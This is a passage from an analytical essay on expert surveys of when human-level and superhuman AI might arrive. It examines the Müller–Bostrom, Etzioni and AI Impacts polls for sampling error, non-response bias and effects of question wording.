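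Writing about timing, Benjamin Kuipers, another computer scientist, said that a barrier can appear from an unexpected direction just when progress seems unstoppable. His example was the mathematician David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel's theorem. Kuipers did not think the theorem itself was an obstacle to AI.

Others rejected the exercise or parts of it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected that the survey assumed a single "impact on humanity" although people would disagree about what was good or bad. "The questions invite us not to think carefully," he wrote. Tom Ziemke thought it odd to make people who doubted HLMI assume that it would exist, and warned that their answers could be hard to interpret. That problem affects the third and fourth questions, on which the groups differed most.

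### Was it eminence that made the difference?

The best check within the survey on whether eminence changes researchers' views is to compare TOP100 with the Greek association, whose members had published AI research but were not chosen for being famous. If eminence changed views, the two groups should have disagreed.

The Greek group and TOP100 gave similar answers to most questions. Both gave 2050 as the year by which HLMI had an even chance of existing, and both put the chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI at 5 percent. They assigned almost the same total probability to the two good outcomes (61 percent in the Greek group and 60 percent in TOP100) and to the two bad ones (19 and 21 percent). The main differences were that the Greek group's date for a 90 percent chance of HLMI was 23 years later and that its members assigned more of their probability to "extremely good".

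Müller and Bostrom explained the pattern of outcomes by contrasting two "technical" groups, the Greek association and TOP100, with two "theoretical" ones, PT-AI and AGI. The "theoretical" label does not fit the AGI group well, because they also write that the vast majority of its participants do technical work. The contrast also does not hold for the speed of the step to superintelligence, where PT-AI's median of 60 percent is close to those of the two technical groups and the AGI group's is much higher, at 90 percent.

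The respondents' interests and type of work explain these differences more plausibly than their eminence does. An interest in general AI went with earlier dates and a faster step to superintelligence. Technical work on more specialised problems went with a lower estimate of catastrophe, whereas even the sceptical PT-AI theorists put its probability at 18 percent.

The answers to the first question also suggest that the AGI group was unusual. Forty-six percent of its members thought that whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) might contribute most to HLMI, while nobody in TOP100 did. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant differences between the groups on this question. Neural networks, the basis of most later progress, came fourth overall with 40 percent, behind cognitive science with 48 percent, and the most cited authors were not notably more likely to choose them.

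Evidence from outside the survey also suggests that AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* grouped public statements made since 2000 by the speaker's field and interpreted each as a year by which human-level AI would be more likely than not. The median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, based on only 13 and 16 statements, respectively.

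This does not prove that the AGI researchers were wrong. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already believe human-level AI is near are more likely to enter AGI research, which would make the subfield's forecasts too early. But it acknowledges that AGI researchers might know more about the subject. It also says that the same selection probably operates on AI as a whole, since optimists are more likely to become AI researchers. If so, the most cited authors may share some of this bias.

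The evidence that eminence had no effect on researchers' answers is weak. It comes from comparing 29 people with 26, and the 26 all belonged to one country's association, where a tenth of members replied. The answers also varied widely. For superintelligence within 30 years, the standard deviation across all respondents was 35 percentage points. With that much spread, the averages of two groups this small could differ by nearly 20 points by chance, so a real difference between famous and ordinary researchers could easily have gone unnoticed.

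Acquaintance with the organisers may also explain why PT-AI and the AGI group gave the highest chances of catastrophe. They were the only two of the four groups that had attended Müller and Bostrom's conferences and knew who was asking, and people interested in the risks of AI may have been more likely to attend or to reply. Theoretical interests, an interest in general AI and acquaintance with the organisers overlap too much in these groups for anyone to separate their effects using the published figures.

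### The effect of pooling

Because the answers were pooled, each group's weight depended on how willing its members were to reply. The AGI conference-goers were 20 percent of the people invited but gave 42 percent of the answers, while the Greek association was 46 percent of those invited and gave 15 percent. TOP100 gave 29 replies, compared with the AGI group's 72, and made up only 17 percent of the pooled answers.

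This weighting pulled the survey's pooled date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI to 2040, the AGI group's own median. It also raised the pooled chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI to 75 percent, higher than the median of every group except AGI. The pooled chance of existential catastrophe was 18 percent, but the average for the other three groups, weighted by number of replies, is about 12 percent. Müller and Bostrom's abstract reports about a one in three chance that superintelligence turns out bad or extremely bad, which would have been closer to one in four without the AGI group.

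Müller and Bostrom's paper reports each group's results separately, and its abstract gives the even-chance date as "around 2040-2050", a range that covers every group's median. Bostrom's book was less transparent about dates. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to the book, Bostrom showed the TOP100 result beside the combined result when he discussed outcomes, but the dates the guide takes from his main text are the combined ones.

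Some later summaries hid the difference by mistakenly giving the pooled dates as TOP100's. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, which credits its figures to Bostrom's book, lists TOP100's dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075, and the reading guide has the same error. The paper and GiveWell both give 2024, 2050 and 2070. Anyone who relied on the wrong dates would have concluded that the most cited AI researchers and the AGI conference-goers gave the same year, 2040, for a 50% chance of HLMI.

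### Walsh's criticism

Walsh objected that the pool contained few leading experts and many AGI researchers, who might be predisposed to expect HLMI early. He conjectured that experts in AI and robotics who did not focus on AGI would be more cautious. When he tested this in 2017, he noticed that Müller and Bostrom's respondents were closer to the readers of a news website than to the experts he surveyed.

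Walsh was right that the AGI group made the pooled date earlier, but this explains only part of the gap. TOP100's even-chance date of 2050 is halfway between the readers' 2039 and his AI authors' 2061. For a 90 percent chance of HLMI, TOP100's 2070 is much closer to the readers' 2060 than to the AI authors' 2109. Even without the AGI conference attendees, the survey would include a group of eminent researchers who expected HLMI well before Walsh's AI authors did, though both surveys defined HLMI the same way.

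J. Mark Bishop, one of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, had made a similar complaint in the comment box. He suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the sample came from a broad range of engineers and technologists who worked in AI. Unlike Walsh, who counted the leading experts among the respondents, Bishop wanted more people with technical experience, whether or not they were well known. The Greek results support Bishop's suggestion, since those 26 researchers gave the same date for a 50 percent chance as the 29 famous ones and a later date for a 90 percent chance.

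## What 80 answers and 29 answers can support

Two kinds of error can affect polls as small as those of the Fellows and TOP100. Chance may bring in an unusual set of people (sampling error), and those who answer may hold different views from those who don't (non-response bias). A formula can estimate the likely size of the sampling error but not of the non-response bias, because nobody recorded the opinions of the people who didn't answer.

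### Chance error among the Fellows

Of the 80 Fellows who replied to Etzioni's poll, 20 said that superintelligence would never come. Imagine that AAAI had put all 193 names in a hat, drawn 80 and got an answer from each. Another draw might have produced 17 such answers, or 24. A 95 percent confidence interval allows for this. It is a range calculated so that, over many draws, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true share for all 193. It extends this far on either side of the observed share:

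margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

Here p is the observed share (0.25), n is the number of answers (80), N is the number of people on the list (193), and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. The last square root corrects for the small population. It equals 0.77 and reduces the margin from 9.5 percentage points to 7.3, so the interval runs from about 18 to 32 percent.

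The correction is needed because the uncorrected formula is meant for samples that are a negligible part of a huge population, and the 80 who replied were 41 percent of the Fellows. Chance can only affect what we infer about the other 113. If all 193 had replied, N − n would be zero, and so would the margin of error.

The correction is valid only for estimating what the 193 Fellows thought. If the Fellows are meant to represent leading AI researchers in general, the correction doesn't apply, and the interval widens to about 16 to 34 percent. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because the Fellows are not a random sample of the world's leading researchers.

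Nobody chose "in the next 10 years". If six of the 193 Fellows had held that view, a random draw of 80 would have missed all six only about 4 percent of the time. So if the draw was random, probably no more than five Fellows held it.

### The 113 Fellows who did not reply

However, AAAI wrote to all 193 Fellows on its list and 80 chose to answer, so the respondents are not a random sample. The safest way to allow for this is to assume the most extreme answers from the 113 who didn't respond. If none of them would have said "never", the share among all 193 was 20/193, or 10 percent. If all of them would have, it was 133/193, or 69 percent.

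| Answer | Share of the 80 replies | 95% interval, if the 80 were a random draw | Outer limits for all 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 25 years | 7.5% | 3–12% | 3–62% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 60–75% | 28–87% |
| Never | 25% | 18–32% | 10–69% |
| At some time, early or late | 75% | 68–82% | 31–90% |

The outer limits require no assumption about why people did not reply. They are always 59 points apart, because 59 percent of the Fellows did not reply. Among all the Fellows, the 75 percent in Dafoe and Russell's proposed headline could be as low as 31 percent, and Etzioni's 92.5 percent could be as low as 38 percent.

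The extremes are unlikely, though. For a majority of all the Fellows to have expected superintelligence within 25 years, 91 of the 113 who did not reply would have had to expect it. That is 81 percent, compared with 7.5 percent of those who replied. For a majority to have thought it would never arrive, 77 of the 113, or 68 percent, would have had to think so, compared with 25 percent of those who replied. It is easy to imagine a smaller difference in that direction, since someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may see no point in answering a question about it.

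A narrower range requires an assumption about the Fellows who didn't reply. The strongest assumption is that their reasons, such as being busy or missing the e-mail, had nothing to do with their opinions. That gives the earlier interval of 18 to 32 percent. A more cautious assumption is that they would have been between half and twice as likely to say "never" as those who replied, which gives 18 to 40 percent. The same assumption puts the share expecting superintelligence within 25 years at 5 to 12 percent.

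One can also assume a direction for the nonresponse bias without assuming its size. If doubters were less likely to reply, the true share for "never" is between 25 and 69 percent. But the question named Bostrom, which may have prompted his critics to answer. In that case, the true share is between 10 and 25 percent. Both assumptions are plausible, and the results Etzioni published are not enough to decide between them.

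The finding that few Fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years therefore holds even if those who did not reply had quite different views, but the share who thought it would never come, a quarter, is much less certain.

Dafoe and Russell wrote in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni's results were "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's. They were probably right, but both polls were missing so many people that many other results would have been consistent too.

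### The median of 29 answers

Outer limits don't help with TOP100's dates, because 71 of the 100 authors gave no answer. When fewer than half of a group reply, the median, or middle answer, for the whole group could be anything. Here it would have been the following year if all 71 had expected HLMI the following year, or "never" if they had all ticked "never". The date of 2050 therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the 29 who answered resemble the rest.

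Even if the 29 respondents are like a random sample of the group of 100, chance could still have moved their median. Putting their answers in order shows how far. Each randomly chosen author is equally likely to fall on the early or the late side of the group's true median, as with a coin toss. The true median can come before the 9th answer only if eight or fewer of the 29 fell on the early side, and the chance of eight or fewer heads in 29 tosses is 1.2 percent. The chance that it comes after the 21st answer is the same. The true median therefore lies between the 9th and 21st answers with about 98 percent confidence, or slightly more, because 29 people are a large part of a group of 100. A respondent who chose the year 5000 doesn't distort this range, since only the order of the answers matters.

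The published tables don't give the years of those two answers, so dating the interval requires the raw data. The data no longer appear on PT-AI's results page, but GiveWell lists an archived copy of the file among its sources, and anyone who has it could look up the two years.

The published standard deviation, a measure of how far answers lie from their mean, can't distinguish a group that disagrees widely from one with a few extreme members. For the even-chance date in TOP100, it is 110 years. Twenty-eight answers of 2051 and one answer of 2650 would produce almost exactly the same mean and standard deviation, though the real answers were surely more varied than that.

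Wide disagreement is still likely. Slate Star Codex noted that in the 2016 broad survey, several researchers were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20 percent chance or less by 2100. When opinions differ that much, replacing a few people in a group of 29 can shift the result by years.

Even a very narrow interval would only show where the group's middle opinion lies, not when HLMI is likely to arrive. In the large expert panel run by Murphy and colleagues, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from the experts' own uncertainty. Recruiting more people helps to estimate the average view more precisely, but it doesn't make each person more certain. Muehlhauser, who wrote GiveWell's review, gave his own 70 percent interval for the arrival of HLMI as something like 10 to 120 years.

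### Asking the people who stayed silent

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who think HLMI is unlikely, or a confused idea, would be less willing to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, for example, told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He called it a waste of time and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and showed no understanding of "the failure of all work in AI".

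Dreyfus declined to take part because of his opinion of AI. Refusals like his bias a poll, unlike missing answers from people who were on holiday or whose addresses Müller and Bostrom had copied wrongly from the web. Some sceptics did respond, however. Nearly 18 percent of the survey's respondents ticked a box for the view that no research method will ever contribute to HLMI. An anonymous respondent wrote, in the comments kept by PT-AI, that AI would go "nowhere worthy" until researchers took Dreyfus's objections into account.

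To find out what the experts who had not replied thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 17 at random from TOP100 and 11 from the Thessaloniki group. They wrote to each personally and urged them to answer, explaining that this would help measure bias. They left out the AGI conference attendees, who they thought were already biased in the other direction, and the Greek association, because they could not tell which of its members had replied.

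Two people from TOP100 eventually agreed to answer, and both expected HLMI earlier than the original 29 respondents had. Their answers averaged about 2015 for a 10 percent chance, 2025 for an even chance and 2030 for a 90 percent chance, which are 9, 25 and 40 years before the group's medians. One person from the Thessaloniki group also replied. Müller and Bostrom concluded that the sample was too small to judge confidently, but that they had found no support for the worry that experts who didn't reply expected HLMI later.

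The design was good. If all 17 had answered, they would have been a fair sample of the 71, and Müller and Bostrom could have estimated the views of the whole group by weighting the original replies at 29 percent and the new ones at 71 percent. Two replies are far too few for this. They also came from the 12 percent who yielded to pressure, and a person with Dreyfus's objections would presumably have been among the other 15.

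Luck could also explain the result. If the silent authors held the same views as the rest, two of them chosen at random would both fall on the early side of the median a quarter of the time. If two-thirds of the silent authors expected later dates than the median, both would still fall on the early side one time in nine. The two replies are therefore only a little over twice as likely in the first case as in the second. In its review, GiveWell was about right to call them "some evidence" against a large bias towards early dates while admitting that they were not much.

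The reply from the Thessaloniki group is weaker support than it first appears. Its dates were earlier than the group's mean, but so were most of the group's, because a few very distant answers had pushed the mean decades beyond the median. This person's date for an even chance was decades later than the median, which is what one would expect if sceptics had not answered the poll.

### Response rate and headcount

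If all 100 of the most cited authors had answered, a statement about what they thought would have no sampling error, despite the group's small size. Müller and Bostrom warned them in the invitation that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". They sent two reminders, ten days apart, but only 29 answered.

GiveWell's review suggested repeating the survey every few years, trying hard to raise the response rate, and perhaps extending the list to the top 300. Raising the response rate would help far more than extending the list. At the same 29 percent rate, a list of 300 would yield 87 answers, and the outer limits for any share would still be 71 points apart. Ninety replies from the original 100 would provide about as many answers, with limits only ten points apart.

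Katja Grace's *FAQ* on the broad surveys describes how organisers can get more replies by paying respondents, announcing the survey in advance, sending many reminders and keeping the topic vague in the invitation. A vague invitation is particularly useful against bias, because people can't refuse over a subject they don't yet know about.

Headcount matters more when the aim is to compare eminent researchers with others. Suppose an organiser wants to detect a difference of ten years between the two groups' mean dates for an even chance of HLMI. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of noticing a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of answers needed from each group is then:

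n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation, d is the difference to be detected, and 0.84 is the multiplier for the 80 percent chance. With TOP100's standard deviation of 110 years, the organiser would need about 1,900 answers from each group. With the 153 years that Müller and Bostrom report for all respondents, the organiser would need about 3,700. Their comparison of 29 answers with 141 could reliably detect only a gap of about 60 to 70 years or more.

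A few very distant dates account for much of this. Answers about a 10 percent chance of HLMI varied less, with a standard deviation of 33 years in TOP100, so about 170 answers from each group would be enough. Comparing medians instead of means would probably also reduce the number of answers needed for the 50 percent date, but we would need the individual answers to calculate by how much.

Even 170 is more people than TOP100 contains. But polling all 100 would remove the chance error on their side of the comparison, leaving only the chance error from sampling the other researchers. With a standard deviation of 153 years, about 1,800 answers from those researchers would be enough to detect the ten-year difference.

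## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Etzioni asked a different question from Müller and Bostrom, so it would be hard to say whether the Fellows and the TOP100 authors disagreed even if all of them had replied. Readers can compare the wordings, because AI Impacts gives Etzioni's question and Müller and Bostrom printed their questionnaire as an appendix.

| | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Etzioni, 2016 |
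|---|---|---|
| Event | HLMI: a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Superintelligence: an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field |
| Form of answer | A year for each of three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) | One of four answers, three of them periods of time |
| "Never" | A box beside each probability, reported separately and left out of the averages | One of the four answers, reported as a share of all replies |
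| Assumption | Science continues without major disruption | None |
| Bostrom's name | Signed on the invitation and the questionnaire | In the opening words of the question |

Answers depend most on which event researchers are asked to predict. A machine as good as a typical accountant, nurse and lawyer would meet much of the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but would be far from superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked only how soon superintelligence might follow HLMI, so they did not collect a date for superintelligence itself.

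The missing assumption could also have led the Fellows to give later answers. A Fellow who thought a war or an economic collapse might stop research had a reason to choose a late period or "never".

### The same researcher in both polls

Suppose that in early 2016 a researcher gives HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2026 and a 50 percent chance by 2060, and expects superintelligence some time after that. This person would enter 2026 and 2060 on Müller and Bostrom's form. The TOP100 medians were 2024 and 2050, and the answers varied so widely that this person's would not stand out.

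The same researcher then receives Etzioni's question. The first period ends in March 2026, and the chance of superintelligence by then must be lower than the 10 percent chance of HLMI. The second ends in March 2041. If the chance of HLMI rises evenly between 2026 and 2060, it reaches about 28 percent by 2041. The chance of superintelligence by then is lower still, so the researcher ticks "In more than 25 years".

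If all 80 Fellows had held this view, Etzioni would have reported that none of them expected superintelligence within 25 years, even though each saw a one-in-ten chance of human-level machines within a decade.

If each Fellow picked the likeliest of the four answers, the 0 percent for "In the next 10 years" shows only that none of the 80 thought superintelligence by March 2026 more likely than not. A Fellow could have given it a probability of up to 50 percent and still picked another answer. If the Fellows instead gave the date by which they were 90 percent sure, as in Walsh's comparison, the result shows even less. Etzioni's four answers can't distinguish a Fellow who put the chance at 10 percent from one who put it at one in a million, a difference that matters to someone deciding whether to prepare for superintelligence.

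### Were the results "entirely consistent"?

Dafoe and Russell argued in MIT Technology Review that the two sets of results were consistent. They said the most popular answer could have been predicted from Bostrom's data, because more than half of his respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50 percent chance of HLMI.

The pooled median in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 2040. That was more than 25 years away at the time of the survey, when 25 years ahead was 2037 or 2038. By the time of Etzioni's poll, 25 years ahead was 2041, so the pooled median was slightly less than 25 years away. The TOP100 median of 2050 was more than 25 years away at both times.

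The slip barely weakens their argument, because superintelligence should take longer than HLMI. The AGI conference attendees were the most optimistic of Müller and Bostrom's groups about timing. Someone who gave their median answers would see about a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2041 and only a 15 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI. That person would also tick "In more than 25 years". Etzioni wanted to show that the Fellows disagreed with enthusiasts, but a typical enthusiast and a typical Fellow would have given the same answer to his question.

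The 20 Fellows who chose "never" are harder to reconcile with Müller and Bostrom's results, and Dafoe and Russell did not try to explain them. On Müller and Bostrom's form, the meaning of "never" depends on the probability beside it. "Never" beside 90 percent means that the chance of HLMI will never reach 90 percent, which someone can believe while still thinking HLMI likely. "Never" beside 50 percent means that HLMI will probably never exist. Of the 170 respondents, 28 (16.5 percent) ticked "never" for 90 percent and seven (4.1 percent) ticked it for 50 percent.

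The right figure to compare with the Fellows' 25 percent depends on what the Fellows meant by "never." A Fellow might give superintelligence a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2041, a 30 percent chance of arriving later, and a 40 percent chance of never arriving. This Fellow thinks superintelligence will probably come, but might well tick "never" because it is the most likely of the four answers. If asked about the same event on Müller and Bostrom's form, the same person would give years for 10 and 50 percent and tick "never" only for 90 percent. If many Fellows reasoned this way, their 25 percent should be compared with the 16.5 percent, and with only 80 and 170 answers, chance could explain the difference.

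If the Fellows meant "never" as a flat denial, their answer should be compared with 4.1 percent or less, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. It could still arise because the two polls asked about different events, since a person may expect machines to match ordinary workers but never far outdo the best minds. Müller and Bostrom did not ask whether superintelligence would ever arrive.

Even within their survey, the number of people who called HLMI impossible depended on the question. About 30 people ticked the box saying that no research method would ever contribute to it, but only seven ticked "never" when asked by what year it would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Most of the 30 must therefore have named a year or left that question blank.

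Dafoe and Russell were right that the results do not conflict. Etzioni's findings on timing are even what one would expect from Müller and Bostrom's survey. But that survey does not support his finding that 25 percent of the Fellows chose "never", because it would have been about as consistent with 5 percent or 40 percent.

### Years or probabilities

Survey organisers can measure the effect of wording by splitting one group of respondents at random and giving each part a different version of the question. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is a framing effect, meaning it comes from how the question was worded. Comparing two separate polls can't isolate this effect, because different people answered them. The organisers of the broad surveys have run randomised wording experiments since 2016.

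The main wording experiment in these polls compares two ways of asking for a forecast. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-probabilities version asked how many years it would be until HLMI was 10, 50 and 90 percent likely to exist. The fixed-years version asked how likely HLMI was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

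*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) explains why the two versions should give the same result. A person's beliefs about when something will happen form a curve showing how likely it is to have happened by each year. Respondents give the years for three set probabilities in the fixed-probabilities version, and the probabilities for three set years in the fixed-years version. Someone with a single curve in mind would report points on it in both cases.

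Researchers in the 2016 survey gave later forecasts for HLMI when asked how likely it was within a fixed number of years than when asked how long it would take to reach a given probability. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that those asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50 percent likely gave a median of 40, while those asked for its probability in 40 years gave a median of 30 percent. The fixed-years question also produced later forecasts for most of the narrower tasks and occupations, as it had in earlier trials with members of the public.

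AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the same effect in the next survey. The effect was larger in the 2023 survey, in which Grace and colleagues gave each participant one version throughout. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50 percent after 17 years for participants given fixed probabilities and after 34 years for those given fixed years.

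The raw answers differ by the same factor, so the curve-fitting did not create the effect. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that people given fixed probabilities gave a median of 20 years until a 50 percent chance of HLMI. Among people given fixed years, the median probability reached 50 percent only at 40 years. For automating retail sales, the median forecast from people given fixed years was a 50 percent chance by 2043. About 85 percent of people given fixed probabilities put the 50 percent chance earlier.

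*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in a 2019 survey of authors from two machine-learning conferences. It used a somewhat easier definition, under which machines need to do only 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Among 289 respondents, asking with fixed probabilities shortened the predicted wait by about 43 percent, after allowing for region, citations, familiarity with AI safety and other characteristics. (The paper gives 57 percent, but its coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to a 43 percent reduction.) The same kind of analysis of the 2016 answers gives a reduction of about 29 percent.

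Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their significant results, including this one, would remain significant after correcting for the number of characteristics they tested, so the 2019 result is weak on its own. But the effect went in the same direction in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 survey was large.

Nobody knows which version of the question produces more accurate forecasts. The organisers of the 2016 survey found no clear guidance in the research on forecasting, so they averaged the two sets of answers. The published dates from these surveys therefore combine both versions, and using only one would have produced different dates.

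### Tasks or occupations

The description of the event affected the forecasts more than the form of the answer did. In each of their surveys, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked some participants about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

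HLMI and full automation are nearly the same event. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but researchers predicted it would come 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The table gives the median answers before any curve-fitting. For the 2019 row, Zhang and colleagues recontacted people from the 2016 survey and asked them about HLMI using the original definition. Only 27 of them were given fixed probabilities and 22 were given fixed years, so that row is much less certain than the others.

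| Survey | Event | Fixed probabilities: wait for a 50% chance | Fixed years: chance by a given time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | HLMI | 40 years | 30% in 40 years |
| 2016 | Full automation | 90 years | 3% in 50 years |
| 2019 (recontacted) | HLMI | 40 years | 10% in 40 years |
| 2023 | HLMI | 20 years | 50% in 40 years |
| 2023 | Full automation | 70 years | 10% in 50 years |

The two effects add up. In 2023, researchers asked about HLMI with fixed probabilities expected machines to outdo people at everything within about 20 years, while those asked about full automation with fixed years gave it a 10 percent chance within 50 years.

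The contrast was greatest for the near future. In 2016, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10 percent, while that of full automation was 0.01 percent. The answers about HLMI were also hard to reconcile with those about single jobs. According to AI Impacts, the median time until a 50 percent chance of automating the job of AI researcher was 50 years, ten years longer than for machines that can do every task, which would include AI research.

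The whole gap can't be attributed to the words "task" and "occupation", because the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, participants gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just predicted that such a job will take a century to automate will find it hard to give an early date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. Researchers could find out with an experiment that varies one of these features at a time.

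Reporters have mostly cited the earlier date. Adamczewski found that the HLMI forecast had spread far more widely than the one for full automation, though the organisers gave them equal prominence. He combined the two, using medians where the organisers had used averages, and got a 50 percent chance by 2073.

### Questions about danger

Some changes of wording make little difference. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked in three ways about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The share of participants who put it above 10 percent was 47 percent when the question was about "future AI advances", 51 percent when it was about people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and 41 percent in a third version. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so it should not be rated more likely than extinction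 from AI advances in general, but chance could explain the four-point difference. Grace and colleagues also gave half of the participants an extra example of AI safety research, about bias, and this did not change how much priority participants thought such research should have.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Comparing the three versions of the question cannot test this, because all of them mention extinction.

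Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were almost a million times lower when the organisers first showed them the odds of some rare events. AI researchers may be harder to sway because they work with numbers, but nobody has repeated the test on them.

### How large a gap could wording produce?

In the 2016, 2019 and 2023 surveys, researchers forecast a longer wait for high-level machine intelligence when asked how likely it was by given years than when asked in what year it would reach given probabilities. The wait was about 1.4, 1.8 and 2 times as long, respectively. The difference in 2023 was 17 years, so a poll of elite researchers and a broad survey that used different formats could differ by that much even if the two groups held identical views. If the polls also described the event differently, the gap could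 reach 70 years or more.

The gaps between the actual polls are smaller than that. TOP100 gave 2050 for a 50 percent chance of HLMI. Grace puts the most comparable figure from the 2016 broad survey at 2057, using only answers in the fixed-probabilities format that Müller and Bostrom had used. But Grace and her colleagues had made the definition of HLMI stricter, partly because they feared that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance. That change could easily account for the seven-year difference, so the difference does not show that eminent researchers expect HLMI sooner.

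The effect of wording on the Fellows' poll is even harder to judge, because nobody has tested its format against the others. Etzioni's answer options were periods of time, as in fixed-years questions, which may have pushed the Fellows towards later dates. The broad survey that began two months later suggests that most conference authors would probably have ticked the same box as most Fellows. In both versions of that survey, the median respondent put a 50 percent chance of HLMI well over 25 years away, and would presumably have put superintelligence that far away too.

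To separate the effect of eminence from that of wording, an organiser would have to ask Fellows and conference authors the same question. The best design would use two wordings and assign them at random within each group. Half of the Fellows and half of a large sample of conference authors would choose from Etzioni's four answers, and the rest would give the years by which they think superintelligence is 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. Both wordings would use the same definition of superintelligence. The organiser could then measure the effect of wording by comparing answers within each group, and the effect of eminence, along with anything that goes with it, such as age, by comparing Fellows with conference authors who saw the same wording. The results would also show whether eminent researchers are less sensitive to wording than others, which nobody has tested with these polls.

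Conference authors and Fellows would have to answer at the same time, because opinions can change quickly. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the forecast date for HLMI in the broad surveys moved 13 years earlier. If an organiser asked conference authors Etzioni's question today and compared their answers with the Fellows' answers from 2016, the difference would mostly reflect what had happened in AI since then.

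## Other votes, interviews and panels of prominent researchers

Nobody has run an experiment of that kind, but organisers have sought the views of prominent researchers in other ways, including a vote in a lecture hall, interviews, committees and a panel that answers new questions every month.

### The Dartmouth vote of 2006

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark 50 years since the summer workshop that founded the field. Müller took part, and he and Bostrom write that many prominent AI researchers attended, including all the living members of the 1956 workshop, along with a few theoreticians and some graduate students funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. The organisers, James Moor and Carey Heckman, asked the participants 39 multiple-choice questions over three days and collected the answers with wireless voting devices. They did not publish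 the results but later gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed three of them.

One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence".

| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11–25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26–50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

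The share who said "never" is far higher than in the later polls, probably because the event is so demanding. The question resembles the conjecture in the proposal for the 1956 workshop that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. A machine might do most jobs well without simulating a sense of humour or a fear of death, so someone could vote "never" and still expect AI to transform the economy. Nine of the 123 voters (7 percent) chose a date within 25 years. Ten years later, a similar share of AAAI Fellows (7.5 percent) chose a date within 25 years for superintelligence.

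Voters were more hopeful about brain science. The organisers asked when we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 people who answered, 25 said within 25 years, including five who thought we already understood them well enough. Only 19 said never. Since only nine people had expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence within 25 years, at least 16 of the 25 must have given a later answer to that question or skipped it. At least 34 of those who voted on the first question did not vote on the second, and Müller and Bostrom do not say how many people were in the room.

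The graduate students' votes are a bigger problem for judging what the field's leaders thought, because they counted equally and the results do not report them separately. If, for example, 40 of the 123 voters were students, the share of the other 83 who said "never" could have been anywhere from 12 percent (10 voters), if all the students said it, to 60 percent (50 voters), if none did.

Around 1972, the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and asked how many years it would take to reach "intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom give his results as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for 20, 19 for 50 and 25 for more than 50. These add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people. Either way, "more than 50 years" was the most common answer, as it was (tied with "never") at Dartmouth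 a generation later. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

The result of a conference vote depends heavily on the conference and who chooses to attend. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 participants filled in a paper questionnaire. They gave machines an even chance of passing the Turing test, which requires passing for a human in conversation, by 2040 and of doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, 81 percent of voters expected machines to simulate all human intelligence only after 2056 or never.

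### Walsh's survey of 2017

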